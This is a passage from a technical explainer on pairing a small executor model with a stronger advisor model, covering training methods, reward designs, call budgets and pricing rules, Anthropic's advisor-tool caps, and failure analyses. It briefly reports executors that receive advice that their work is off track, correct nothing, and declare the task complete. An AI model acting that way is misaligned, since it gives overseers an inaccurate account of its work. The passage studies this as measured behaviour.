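The executor worked out that *p* + *q* = 1/3 and called the advisor, whose reply was limited to 512 tokens. The advisor explained that the probability of a total of 7 is 2*pq* + 1/9. The executor combined the two facts:

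2*p*(1/3 − *p*) + 1/9 = 47/288

This equation has two solutions, 5/24 and 1/8. The question left out which of the two faces is more likely, so the advisor couldn't have chosen between the solutions. The executor still had the original problem and correctly chose 5/24. An executor that copied advice without checking it against the task would be much more vulnerable to such omissions.

The third stage hardly changed accuracy in mathematics, but it reduced the executor's calls by 35% to 40% on relatively easy problems and by only about 3% on the hardest. In programming, it raised accuracy substantially. Kim and colleagues suggest that advice on a mathematics problem is often close to the final answer, whereas advice on a program still has to be turned into working code.

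### Results on mathematics and coding

After training, the executor called the advisor more often on harder problems. It did so for about 20% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and about 85% of the harder AIME problems. The correlation between difficulty and call rate was negative before training and rose to 0.75.

Kim and colleagues compared the pair with a hypothetical perfect problem-level router, which knows in advance how often each model solves every problem. It sends the strong model only the problems where that model does better, starting with the cheapest. On AMC23, a set of problems from another American mathematics contest, the trained pair beat this router at several levels of spending. This is possible because the executor can ask the strong model for only the step it is missing, whereas the router must request a whole solution or nothing.

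The pair also generally beat real routers and cascades at similar cost, especially on small budgets. This result depends on how the researchers measured cost, which was one unit for each token the advisor reads and six for each token it writes. When they counted calls instead, several routers and cascades did better on the easier mathematics sets. The saving therefore comes mainly from shorter calls rather than fewer calls.

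The test with planted passwords and access keys, described earlier, provides exact figures for programming. These are for the question-writer without the extra privacy training, with replies limited to 2,048 tokens:

| Arrangement | Ordinary problems | Problems with a secret | All problems | Advisor cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 28.2% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 0 |
| Trained pair | 42.3% | 32.9% | 34.8% | 5,059 units |
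| Advisor model alone | 52.3% | 37.3% | 40.4% | 31,497 units |

Over all problems, the pair closed 82% of the gap between the two models for 16% of the strong model's cost. On the ordinary problems alone, it closed 59%. The secrets inflate the first figure because models working alone often found the right method but mishandled the secret, and because the third training stage included problems with secrets. The cost figure excludes the computing needed to run the executor and the question-writer.

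More seriously, the comparison includes no executor trained for just as long to solve the problems by itself. This makes it hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from the advice and how much from the extra training.

### Penalties for calling and for not calling

According to Kim and colleagues, SWE-Protégé, which trains a small software agent to seek help, imposes a hard penalty on every run in which the agent never asks for it. Their own method instead rewards the model for not asking for help on easy problems.

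Suppose the executor can repair a certain bug alone in 15 of 16 attempts. It learns to do so without calling the advisor under Kim and colleagues' rule. SWE-Protégé's rule still penalizes a correct repair made without a call, so the executor learns to make a call it rarely needs.

The penalty is easier to defend when the executor usually fails and hardly ever asks for help, because an executor that never asks can't learn that asking helps. Zeng and colleagues ran into this problem with Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning alone, the model rarely produced a properly formatted request and ended up about as accurate as it was without help.

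An alternative to a penalty is to fine-tune the model first, which means training it to imitate examples. Huang and colleagues got the same small model to call by fine-tuning it on texts with call commands inserted at random points. The model could then learn through reinforcement learning which calls were useful.

Their reward also combines the two approaches. It compares several attempts at the same problem, some with help and some without:

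- If at least one attempt succeeded without help, every unaided success earns 1.5. A success with help earns 1 minus the strong model's share of the text.
- If only attempts with help succeeded, an attempt that never called loses a point.
- If every attempt failed, those that called earn a small reward equal to the strong model's share of the text.

Not calling the advisor therefore loses the executor a point only on problems where calling has just been shown to help. The comparison also stays up to date as the executor improves, whereas a mark based on 16 earlier attempts can become outdated.

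The bonus for unaided success greatly limited use of the strong model. When Huang and colleagues reduced it from 1.5 to 1, the strong model's share of the text rose from 1.07% to 4.10%, while accuracy barely changed, from 49.5% to 49.3%. Almost three-quarters of the strong model's text in that version was therefore unnecessary. Removing the small reward for calling the strong model on unsolved problems lowered its share to 0.65% and reduced accuracy by two points.

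Zeng and colleagues penalize requests to the advisor according to the question's difficulty. If the executor can answer a question alone, any request incurs the full penalty. On harder questions, the penalty grows with the number of exchanges. With a penalty weight of 0.8, one executor made 0.43 fewer exchanges per question than with no penalty, but its accuracy fell by 3.3 points because the penalty removed some useful exchanges as well as wasteful ones.

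The call rate can also fall and then rise again during training. In *EdgeWise* (2026), an executor that had just learned to hand steps to a strong model handed over far too many. A penalty drove the rate down, but the rate later rose and settled at around 40% of steps. The researchers attribute the rise to a finer signal about which individual calls helped. A developer who judged progress only by the falling number of calls might have stopped training too soon.

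### Training on long tasks

The executor in *Learning to Ask* can call the advisor only once per problem. A longer task has many points where it could call, and a reward at the end doesn't show which call changed the outcome. In *Sibyl*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this out by replaying failed runs.

Their main executor was Qwen3-0.6B, and the strong model was Qwen3.7-Max. They used ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, and WebShop, an online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a customer's description. The strong model reads the whole history but returns only one action, which the program carries out immediately. The strong model therefore takes over a single step rather than giving advice that the executor could ignore.

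The training has three stages:

1. The executor learns to do the tasks without calling. It imitates some of the strong model's actions, practises by reinforcement learning, and learns from short written lessons about its past runs.
2. The researchers collect runs that failed. At up to three steps in each run, they ask the strong model what it would have done. If its action differs, they substitute it and let the executor finish. If the run now succeeds, that step becomes an example of when to call.
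3. The executor practises with calls allowed, and each call receives extra credit or blame.

In one shopping task, the executor was about to buy an ottoman without choosing its size, which would have scored 0.80. The strong model chose the required size, and the executor then pressed the same "buy now" button and scored 1.00. Everything else was identical, so the difference must be due to choosing the size.

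The third stage extends this idea to ordinary practice runs. When several attempts reach exactly the same situation, the method compares their results:

*credit for a call* = average result of the attempts that called − average result of those that did not

Suppose eight attempts reach the same product page. Four call the advisor, and three of them succeed. The other four continue alone, and one succeeds. The credit for calling is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. Fang and colleagues multiply this by 0.25 and add it to the usual reward signals. They don't penalize calls, but rely on the comparison to discourage useless ones and on the written lessons to teach the executor to handle similar situations alone.

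### Advice or practice

The untrained executor solved less than 1% of the tasks on either benchmark. The results after training show how much of the improvement came without any calls:

| Arrangement | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld calls per task | WebShop success | WebShop calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max alone | 82.4% | – | 46.4% | – |
| Executor after stage 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 60.8% | 0 |
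| Executor after stage 3 | 95.2% | 0.8 | 80.4% | 3.9 |
| Executor trained only to work alone | 91.7% | 0 | 80.6% | 0 |

After the first stage, the tiny executor already did better than the strong model on both benchmarks. The later stages seem to add almost 20 points on WebShop, but the executor in the last row, which is the same size, completed just as many purchases without making any calls. It had imitated the strong model and then practised with a different reinforcement learning method. The executor that made calls earned a higher average score, 90.7 against 86.7, because its unsuccessful purchases were closer to what the customer wanted.

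For narrow, repetitive work, a developer should therefore first check whether training alone is enough. Calls are easier to justify on ALFWorld, where they raised success above that of any no-call method with less than one call per task. A larger executor, with 1.7 billion parameters, also beat the best no-call training, by 5.4 points on ALFWorld and 7.3 on WebShop. It made only 0.3 and 0.2 calls per task, respectively, so part of its lead may come from what it learned in training.

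Advice mattered more in Huang and colleagues' mathematics tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised their 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 42.5% to 44.1%, while training it to call the strong model raised the score to 49.5%. The strong model scored 54.1%.

They also tested the trained executor without access to the strong model. On the easier problem sets it scored 60.3%, slightly above the 59.5% of the model trained alone. On the hardest sets it scored 11.9%, below that model's 13.2%. The executor had come to depend on help with difficult problems, so an outage would lower its scores most on those.

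### Changing one of the models

An executor trained with one advisor can often work with another. When Zeng and colleagues swapped the training advisor for the more capable Qwen3-Max, accuracy rose by about three points without retraining. Fang and colleagues also improved success on both benchmarks by switching to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kim and colleagues trained with a fairly small open advisor, and most of the benefit generally remained with advisors from other families, although the balance of cost and accuracy varied. A developer can therefore train with a cheap advisor and pay for an expensive one only once the executor is in use.

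Huang and colleagues found an exception, in which replacing their 8-billion-parameter strong model with a 14-billion-parameter one slightly lowered accuracy. They attribute the drop to the executor receiving different text than it had in training. Their strong model continues the executor's solution directly, sometimes mid-sentence, so a change in style may disrupt the work more than it would in a separate message of advice.

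Changing the executor is harder, because the skill of asking is in its weights. The marks also depend on what that particular model can do. If the old version solved a problem in six of 16 attempts and the new one solves it in 14, the new one should no longer call the advisor on that problem, so the developer has to repeat the training from the first stage.

### What training requires

A written instruction to call the advisor costs almost nothing and works with a model that the developer only rents. However, it can't easily get the model to match its calls to the difficulty of each step. Anthropic's mandatory rule, for instance, led Opus to make unnecessary calls on simple steps. Training did achieve this, but the executors in these experiments had only 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. None of the projects tested whether training would beat good instructions for a much more capable executor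 such as Claude Haiku.

These methods require access to the executor's weights and thousands of tasks with answers that a program can check. Fang and colleagues' method also requires returning a task to an earlier step and continuing differently, which is simple in a simulated shop but impossible in a conversation with a real customer.

Training also adds computing costs. Kim and colleagues used eight high-end graphics processors and trained separate systems for mathematics and programming, each with six question-writers. Fang and colleagues spent $105 on calls to the strong model during training for ALFWorld and $146 for WebShop. The savings over having the strong model do everything would cover these sums after about 1,800 ALFWorld tasks and 2,200 WebShop tasks.

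That estimate leaves out 150 and 206 hours of processor time. If an hour costs $2, the break-even points rise to about 6,900 and 8,600 tasks. For WebShop, the revised estimate is still too favorable to asking, because the executor that learned to work alone completes as many purchases without the cost of advisor calls.

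## Setting and enforcing a call budget

Training can teach an executor which problems deserve a call, but it can't limit the bill when a task goes wrong in an unfamiliar way. Developers therefore also set limits from outside, and they have four kinds to choose from:

| Budget | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per task | At most three calls | The cost of each call |
| Tokens per call | At most 2,048 tokens of advisor output | The number of calls and the length of the transcript |
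| Average spend over many tasks | 10 cents per task over a month | The bill for any single task |
| Price per call | A call must raise the chance of success by at least three points | The total |

A cap on the number of calls is the simplest budget, but it limits spending only loosely. By the cost formula given earlier, a call to Fable 5.2 with 1,600 tokens of output costs 22 cents when the transcript is 20,000 tokens long and 70 cents when it is 80,000. Two calls can cost from 45 cents to $1.41, and more on a longer task. Limiting the advisor's output hardly narrows that range, because most of the difference comes from its input.

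An average budget suits a company with a monthly spending limit, since tasks that need no advice leave more money for the hard ones. It is also the most difficult to apply directly, because the program has to decide whether to make a call in today's task without knowing how much next week's tasks will need one.

### How a price keeps spending to an average

A price per call solves this problem. Suppose an agent gets five kinds of task equally often, and one call to the advisor raises its success rate on them by 30, 12, 6, 2 and 0 percentage points. The company can afford two calls for every five tasks, so it should use them on the first two kinds.

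The program can reach that result without counting calls. If it calls the advisor only when the gain exceeds 10 points, it will call on exactly those two kinds of task. A threshold of 4 points would also allow calls for the 6-point gain and exceed the budget, while a threshold of 20 would leave half the budget unused. The company only has to adjust the threshold until average use matches the budget.

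In general terms, with *S* for the success rate, *N* for the average number of calls per task and *B* for the budget:

1. The company wants the calling policy with the highest *S* among all those with *N* no greater than *B*.
2. It looks instead for the policy with the highest *S* − *κN*, where *κ* is the price of a call.
3. It raises *κ* if that policy makes more than *B* calls per task, and lowers it if the policy makes fewer.

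To see why this works, let *S*\* and *N*\* belong to the best policy at price *κ*. Every other policy has *S* − *κN* ≤ *S*\* − *κN*\*, which rearranges to

*S* ≤ *S*\* − *κ*(*N*\* − *N*)

If the other policy makes no more calls than *N*\*, the subtracted term is zero or positive, so its success rate can't be higher than *S*\*. This is a Lagrangian relaxation, and *κ* is the multiplier.

The method can't meet every call budget exactly. In the example, no value of the per-call penalty gives an average of 0.5 calls per task, because the average jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 when the penalty drops below 6 points. To average 0.5, the program would have to call the advisor on a random half of the 6-point tasks.

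Sowietzki and colleagues note that ARIA's return, one point for success minus *κ* for each call, has this form. But they fixed *κ* before training, so ARIA is not trained to meet any particular average spend.

Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, describes a router that adjusts its price while it works. It picks one of three models for each prompt, with costs that differ by a factor of about 530, and the operator sets a ceiling on the average cost per prompt. After every prompt, the router updates the price:

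*new price* = *old price* + 0.05 × (*recent average cost* / *ceiling* − 1)

The price stays between 0 and 5. If recent spending is 20% over the ceiling, the price rises by 0.01 and the router becomes slightly less likely to choose an expensive model for the next prompt. If spending is 20% under, the price falls by the same amount. The latest prompt makes up only 5% of the recent average, so a single expensive answer has little effect on the price. As a safety measure, the router also excludes the most expensive models while the price is above zero.

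On 1,824 test prompts, spending stayed within 0.4% of the budget, and it did not exceed the ceiling by more than about 4% in any experiment. A router without this feedback spent up to 6.9 times its target after one model's quality dropped. Taberner-Miller has no proof that the rule always keeps spending within the budget, because the design doesn't meet the assumptions of the known theorems.

The same rule could set a consultation price, *κ*, that rises whenever advisor spending is ahead of the monthly plan. Agents would be a harder test of the rule than single prompts, because the cost and quality of a single prompt are known after one answer, whereas an agent may make four calls before anyone knows whether the first one helped.

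An average also lets a single runaway task spend a great deal. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) addresses this with a hard budget for each task and two adjustments after every model call. If the call cost more than the allowance for that step, the router immediately raises the price, so the next step favours cheaper models. To respond to trends, the router also compares a moving average of recent costs with an equal share of the budget, and loosens or tightens the task's spending plan accordingly.

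### Advising early, in important states or after mistakes

With a cap, a call made now is a call the executor can't make later. Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man teacher faced the same problem, with 1,000 pieces of advice to spend over hundreds of practice games. Torrey and Taylor compared four rules:

- **Early advising:** The teacher advises at every step until the budget is gone, since a beginner knows least at the start.
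- **Importance advising:** The teacher advises only in states where the choice of action matters.
- **Mistake correcting:** The student announces its next move, and the teacher advises only if the state is important and the move is wrong.
- **Predictive advising:** The teacher does the same, but predicts the student's move from its earlier play.

They defined the importance of a state as the gap between the best and the worst action available in it:

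*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *Q* is the trained teacher's estimate, and the maximum and minimum are taken over the actions available in state *s*. Suppose Pac-Man reaches a junction with a ghost close by on the left. The teacher estimates 1,500 more points for going up, 1,450 for going right and 1,000 for going left, so the importance is 500. In an empty corridor, it estimates 1,500 for moving on and 1,480 for turning back, so the importance is 20. With a threshold of 200, the teacher gives advice only at the junction.

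In Pac-Man, mistake correcting did best overall. When teacher and student used the same learning method and the same description of the game, importance advising was slightly but consistently better than early advising. Predictive advising depended on the quality of the predictions. It matched mistake correcting for one kind of student, even though the teacher predicted only 79% of moves correctly. With a student that used a different description of the game, accuracy fell to 61%, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising.

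The differences were smaller in a second test, where the student had to get an underpowered car up a hill by rocking it back and forth and the teacher could give advice 100 times. The comparison also gives the rules that use importance an advantage, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best one, while early advising has nothing to tune.

Saving advice for later wasn't always best. Pac-Man students whose description of the game limited them to lower scores gained most from advice in their first ten games, and the best thresholds for them were low enough to use it up that quickly. When teacher and student both used a description that allows higher scores, the best thresholds spread the advice over 20 to 100 games. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* later found that the choice of teacher matters too, and that it's important to consider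 how much a teacher's score varies relative to its average, as well as the average itself.

These rules don't transfer directly to a paid advisor. The Pac-Man teacher could watch every step, and only its advice was limited. For a language model, reading the transcript is usually the larger part of the cost, so asking the advisor whether the executor is about to make a mistake uses up a call. The program has to estimate importance from signals that cost little to obtain, such as a failed test or the stage of the task. A final check comes closest to mistake correcting, since the advisor can see what the executor is about to deliver, but the developer pays for it even when the work is correct.

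### One call and three chances to use it

A small calculation shows how to spread a limited number of calls. Suppose a task has three decision points and the budget allows one call. The value of calling at each point is a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and the program learns it only on reaching that point. The best policy comes from working backwards:

1. At the last point, there is nothing left to save the call for. The program calls whatever the value is, and gets 0.5 on average.
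2. At the middle point, keeping the call is therefore worth 0.5, so the program calls if the value is higher than that. This happens half the time, with an average value of 0.75. Otherwise it waits and gets 0.5 on average. Arriving here with the call unused is worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625.
3. At the opening point, the program calls only if the value is above 0.625. This happens 37.5% of the time, with an average value of 0.8125. The whole policy is worth 0.375 × 0.8125 + 0.625 × 0.625 ≈ 0.70.

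The thresholds are 0.625, 0.5 and 0. Calling at once would give 0.5 on average, and a program given all three values in advance could raise that to 0.75. Using the thresholds achieves almost four-fifths of that improvement.

The right threshold also depends on how many calls are left. With two calls for the same three points, the threshold at the first point drops from 0.625 to 0.375. The program should then make a call worth 0.5 at that point, though it should wait if it has only one call.

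ARIA's table leaves out the number of calls remaining, which keeps it small. Replacing the "earlier advice" entry with the exact number of calls left would double the table from 24 rows to 48, and each SWE-bench controller had only about 800 usable training decisions to fill it.

The omission may do little harm. In the example, the best single threshold for all three points is about 0.46, and a program that used it would average 0.66, which is 0.04 less than with the ideal thresholds. ARIA can do better than a constant threshold because its table includes the stage of the task.

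*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its agent has one limit on tool calls and another on output tokens. Before each step, the agent uses the amount left under each limit and the evidence gathered so far to choose whether to search again, break the question into parts or commit to an answer. The exact number of calls and tokens a step will use isn't known until it ends, so the agent chooses based on an estimate and deducts the actual amount afterwards.

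Real tasks don't meet the example's assumptions. Nobody can observe the value of a call, a good opening plan may make later calls less useful, and the range of possible values changes during the task. On SWE-bench, the largest estimated gains came from calls just before delivery. If those estimates are roughly right, an executor with one call should save it for the end unless an earlier call is expected to help more, which should be rare. Developers can apply this without a trained controller by instructing the executor to keep one call for the final check.

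### A higher price and a higher cap

Sowietzki and colleagues tested how ARIA responds to a higher consultation price on SWE-bench. They raised *λ*, the setting that determines the price, from 0.10 to 0.35 and 0.50:

| *λ* | Price per call | Calls per task | Success | Cost | Excess recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.9 points | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 | 0.37 |
| 0.35 | 10.3 points | 2.03 | 34.0% | $18.78 | 0.15 |
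| 0.50 | 14.7 points | 1.55 | 29.3% | $16.63 | 0.11 |

Raising the price reduced the number of calls, as intended, but a fivefold increase cut the bill by only a quarter and lowered the success rate by almost 19 points. At the highest price, ARIA did about as well as random placement, which had a 28.0% success rate and cost $17.33.

With a penalty of 10.3 points per call, a controller should drop only calls that add less than that to the success rate. Here, making 0.75 fewer calls per task lowered success by 14 points, or almost 19 points per call. Even at the new penalty, the original table's return would be 0.48 − 2.78 × 0.103 = 0.19, compared with 0.34 − 2.03 × 0.103 = 0.13 for the table built for that penalty.

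The way Sowietzki and colleagues built the new tables may explain this. Instead of retraining ARIA, they took the training runs recorded at the original price, charged the new price for each call, and recalculated the averages. In those runs, a controller that stayed silent mid-task often still called before delivery, so the averages for silence include the benefit of later calls that the new table may cancel. They acknowledge that the test does not show what retraining at each price would achieve. With 50 tasks, chance could also account for part of the loss. The sweep therefore probably exaggerates the damage from a higher price.

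They also raised the cap from four to ten calls for the arrangement that consults at every decision point:

| Constant calling | Success, four calls | Success, ten calls | Cost, four calls | Cost, ten calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 34.0% | 54.7% | $21.39 | $27.81 |
| Terminal-Bench | 35.3% | 39.3% | $27.94 | $34.68 |
| τ²-bench | 87.5% | below 86% | $9.01 | $14.05 |

Raising the cap from four calls to ten helped a lot on SWE-bench, because the calls then usually lasted until the final check instead of often running out before it. With ten calls, constant calling solved more tasks than ARIA but cost $5.72 more, and its excess recovery was about the same (0.36, against 0.37 for ARIA). A developer who can afford about twice as many calls may not need a trained controller for this kind of work.

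The gain on Terminal-Bench was two tasks out of 50, which is within the normal variation between runs, and excess recovery didn't change. Average use rose by only 0.82 calls per task, so the old cap had limited few tasks.

On τ²-bench, the success rate fell while the cost rose by more than half. Excess recovery turned negative, which at that cost means a success rate below 86%. Tasks there have so many decision points that the executor uses up even ten calls long before the conversation ends. The extra advice came in the first half, where the executor needed little of it because it already solved most of these tasks alone.

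A developer whose budget changes often could train one controller for several budgets. *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B as the controller and OpenAI's o3 as the expert, with a low, medium or high budget stated in the prompt. In low-budget mode, the controller never called the expert during training when the prompt forbade it, but learned to make occasional calls when the prompt only said to avoid them. A strict ban limits spending more reliably, but it prevents the controller from learning the few cases where a call is worth the money.

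### The call cap in Anthropic's tool

Anthropic's advisor tool has no limit on calls unless the developer sets one. After the limit is reached, each call returns an error and the executor continues without advice, so the only signs of a limit that is too low are weaker results and error codes in the log. The executor may use all its calls during a difficult repair and have none left for a final check.

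Anthropic changed the meaning of the cap in the autumn of 2026. The September version of its documentation described it as "a per-request cap, not a per-conversation cap". The December version applies it to a whole turn, which can span many requests. "Turn" here has Bolin's broad sense, from the user's message to the final reply.

The difference is large for agents that run tools on the developer's side. In the login example, the developer's program sends a new request every time it returns a test result or a file's contents. Under the September rule, a cap of two allowed two consultations in each of those requests, so a task with 40 requests could have up to 80 consultations. Under the December rule, the same cap allows two for the whole repair. A developer who chose a low number as a loose safeguard now has a strict limit without changing any code.

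A request counts as part of the same turn if it resumes a paused response or if its last message contains only tool results. A message with ordinary text starts a new turn and resets the count. Anthropic's reminder to consult the advisor also resets the count, but the program sends it only when the executor hasn't called the advisor yet, so the reset does no harm. A program that adds a written status note after every tool result would reset the count each time, which would effectively bring back the per-request limit.

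The count also starts again when the user sends a follow-up question. To limit calls across a whole conversation, the developer's program has to count them itself and remove the advisor from the list of tools once they reach the limit. Earlier advice can stay in the transcript.

The program can't remove the tool while a call is pending, because the server then has no tool to run and rejects the request. The December documentation adds a second restriction. The program sends the executor's stored reasoning back with the conversation, and some newer models check that nothing before that reasoning, including the list of tools, has changed. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that Fable 5.2 enforces this check for every account, and that Haiku 5.5, a likely executor, can also return an error after such a change.

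A developer can avoid the error with a setting that makes the server drop the executor's stored private reasoning. The executor keeps the visible transcript and the advice, but the setting has to stay on for the rest of the conversation. Changing the cap mid-conversation has the same effect as removing the tool, since both edit the tool list, so it is better to choose the cap before the task starts.

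LiteLLM enforces its cap much more harshly. When it runs the advisor loop for models from companies other than Anthropic, it allows five calls by default, and if the executor attempts a sixth, the whole request fails. Code that finishes a task with an Anthropic executor can therefore fail with an OpenAI one. Setting the limit to zero makes the request fail at the first advisor call, so a developer who wants to switch the advisor off has to leave the tool out.

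### Limiting the length of advice

Anthropic added a limit on the advisor's output in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), about two months after the tool's launch. It applies to each call separately. Anthropic tested three settings on hard reasoning problems, with 40 tasks per setting:

| Limit per call | Average advisor output | Calls cut short |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,200 to 5,900 tokens | – |
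| 2,048 tokens | 630 to 840 tokens | About 0% |
| 1,024 tokens | 370 to 480 tokens | About 10% |

The 2,048-token limit reduced the advisor's average output to about a seventh of its previous length, which was far below the limit, because the advisor fits its answer to the tokens it has left.

Anthropic found no difference in accuracy between the settings, but 40 tasks are too few to detect a small one. If an executor solves about half the tasks, chance alone often produces a difference of 10 percentage points between two sets of 40, so a real loss would have to reach roughly 20 points to stand out. The test rules out a very large loss, but developers still have to check for smaller ones on their own tasks.

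Anthropic recommends starting at 2,048 tokens. Lowering the limit to 1,024, the minimum, saves about 310 more tokens per call, or just over a cent at Fable 5.2's price, but cuts off one answer in ten. That seems worthwhile only for the cheapest tasks.

Asking the advisor to be brief is less effective than setting a token limit. LiteLLM suggests an instruction to answer in under 100 words, which it says shortens the output by 35% to 45%. But a word limit applies to the visible advice, and most of the advisor's output is reasoning. Anthropic warns that the advisor can exceed such a limit, and suggests asking for about 80% of the length the developer will accept. The two methods work together, since the instruction shapes the advice and the token limit guarantees a maximum. Kim and colleagues found that when the executor writes its own questions, a limit can also change the content of its questions.

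### Keeping to a sum of money

A developer can cap the executor's output per request or give it a token budget for the task, but the advisor's tokens don't count towards either limit. Anthropic bills and lists advisor calls separately, so a program that enforces a spending limit has to add up those entries itself.

Checking the total after each call isn't enough, because one late call can cost more than everything before it. The program should estimate the next call in advance. Suppose a task has $1.00 for advice from Fable 5.2, and the opening plan used 22 cents. With a limit of 2,048 output tokens, the advisor's output can cost at most 8 cents per call:

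- At 80,000 tokens of transcript, the next call would cost up to 64 + 8 = 72 cents. The remaining 78 cents cover it.
- At 90,000 tokens, it would cost up to 72 + 8 = 80 cents. The program should remove the advisor before sending the request.

Anthropic's token-counting function covers only the executor's first step in a request. For a rough estimate of the advisor's input, Anthropic suggests running the count again with the advisor model selected. The program also needs a margin in its budget, because the executor can write more text or call the advisor twice before the request ends and the program regains control.

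Some products have no cap. The Managed Agents service offers no way to limit advisor calls or tokens. In Claude Code, users can only ask for more or fewer consultations in their instructions, or turn the advisor off. Anthropic notes that turning it off mid-session doesn't discard the main model's stored prompt. Users who pay by the token are charged the advisor's rates for consultations. For subscribers, consultations count towards the plan's usage limits, except that on some plans a Fable advisor draws on separately paid credits, which the user must agree to first.

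For these products, a company has to set its limits at a higher level. Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* describes hard spending caps on the Enterprise plan for the whole organisation, for single users or for each member of a group. These caps cover all of a person's usage, so they can't reserve money for advice or stop only the advisor. The plan's usage reports break spending down by model, so a company that uses Fable only as an advisor can see how much its consultations cost.

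## What the executor does with advice, and what the advisor can catch

To learn how advice changes the way tasks fail, Sowietzki and colleagues had a judge model read more than 1,600 failed runs from their experiments with ARIA and its rivals. The judge chose the main cause of each failure from a list of 14, which covers poor system design, breakdowns between agents and inadequate checking of the work. On SWE-bench, the causes changed with the timing of the advice:

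| Arrangement | Failures mainly from poor checking | Failures mainly from ignored advice |
|---|---|---|
| Executor-only | 86% | – |
| Orchestrator's choice | 83% | 0% |
| Random placement | 68% | 16% |
| Fixed rules | 46% | 47% |
| ARIA | 34% | 58% |

When the executor worked alone, its failures usually came from delivering work it hadn't checked properly. With ARIA, they more often came after the advisor had given relevant advice that the executor didn't act on.

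Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the judge and the advisor, so it may have rated its own advice as relevant too often. Sowietzki and colleagues therefore read 40 of the failed runs themselves and agreed with the judge on the main cause in 35. For the ARIA runs, they agreed in only 7 of 10, so the true share of ignored advice could well be 10 or 15 percentage points away from 58%.

The sample gives firmer evidence that executors can fail to act on advice. In every advised run where the final check judged the work off track, the executor received the advice, corrected nothing, and declared the task complete.

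### What the 58% measures

The 58% is a share of failures, so it doesn't mean the executor ignored most of the advice. ARIA failed in 78 of 150 attempts, and based on the published shares, about 45 of those failures came mainly from ignored advice. Following the advice would probably not have rescued all 45. If it had, the pair would have solved 78% of the tasks, whereas the advisor solved only 62% working alone.

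Part of the shift also comes from how the judge labels failures. Suppose an executor delivers a repair that misses a second faulty file. If it worked alone, the judge labels the failure as poor checking. If an advisor had warned it about that file, the judge can label the same mistake as ignored advice. Failures did fall with ARIA, from 123 to 78, but some of the remaining ones are the same failures with a different label.

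The executor ignored advice most often just before delivery, 36% to 40% of the time on SWE-bench. Consulting the advisor also raised success most at that stage. On τ²-bench, the executor ignored less than 7% of advice at every stage. The rates may differ because advice on SWE-bench takes more work to follow. Just before delivery, the executor has a finished repair and clean output, and following the advice means reopening the task. In a τ²-bench customer conversation, it often only has to change its next message.

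### From ignoring advice to copying it

How often executors follow advice can vary widely between systems. *Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose executor writes a short memo about its next step at the start of a task and at intervals afterwards. Three other models, none much stronger than the executor, review the memo. Across 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, the reviewers proposed a different step in only 12 of 186 reviewed rounds. The executor adopted part of the proposal in two of those 12 rounds and kept to its plan in the other ten.

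In one of the two, a request to a protein database had failed with an uninformative error, and a reviewer suggested printing the database's raw reply. The reply revealed a mistake in the query, and the executor corrected it and retrieved the data within two more calls.

The agent solved 78 tasks, while the executor alone solved 62. Two partly adopted suggestions can't explain a gain of 16 tasks. Writing the memo may itself have helped, or the results may have differed for other reasons, since each setup was run only once. An arrangement may therefore be succeeding even when the executor adopts little of the advice, and its success may have causes other than the advice.

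*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem when it paired coding agents with a critic, a model that reads the run every few steps and comments on it. The critic in this test was Claude Opus 4.6. When it could give detailed advice, the agent copied more than 30% of the lines in its final change directly from the critic in 23 of 50 tasks. When the critic was limited to general guidance, this happened in one task.

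The agent also solved more tasks with detailed advice, 32 against 22, but mainly because Opus was in effect writing the code. When Opus offered several possible repairs without choosing one, the agent tended to pick a wrong one and present it confidently. An executor that copies advice therefore benefits from the advisor's competence, but its own judgement doesn't improve.

### Getting the executor to act on advice

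The easiest remedy, which Anthropic suggests, is to tell the executor to give the advice "serious weight" and to depart from it only if a step fails in practice or a primary source contradicts a specific claim. Under this instruction, the executor can't reject the advice just because its own test passes. In the login example, the tests can pass while a second file that no test covers is still faulty.

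When the executor's evidence conflicts with the advice, Anthropic recommends the second call described earlier, in which the executor sets out both sides. The advisor has already seen the evidence but may have given it too little weight. The call also records the disagreement in the transcript, which wouldn't happen if the executor silently changed course. However, it uses up part of the call budget, and Anthropic has published results only for whole sets of instructions, so nobody outside the company knows how much this instruction contributes.

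The wording of the advice matters too. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) reports that small executors with four billion parameters gained more from being told exactly what to do than from being asked to reason more carefully. A small model may be unable to tell when general guidance applies. A much larger executor working on financial questions gained mostly from general directives, such as covering every company or person named in the question.

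Either the executor or the advisor can be trained. SWE-Protégé trains its executor to act on guidance, and Kim and colleagues rewarded their executor for giving a correct final answer after calling the advisor. Rewarding correctness is safer than rewarding obedience, because an executor that learns only to comply will also follow bad advice.

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, left the executor unchanged and trained the advisor to give advice that the executor could use. The method has three steps:

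1. The program stops a run at a random early point, and the advisor writes 16 different pieces of advice.
2. The executor continues from that same point with each piece of advice in turn.
3. Training makes the advice that led to success more likely.

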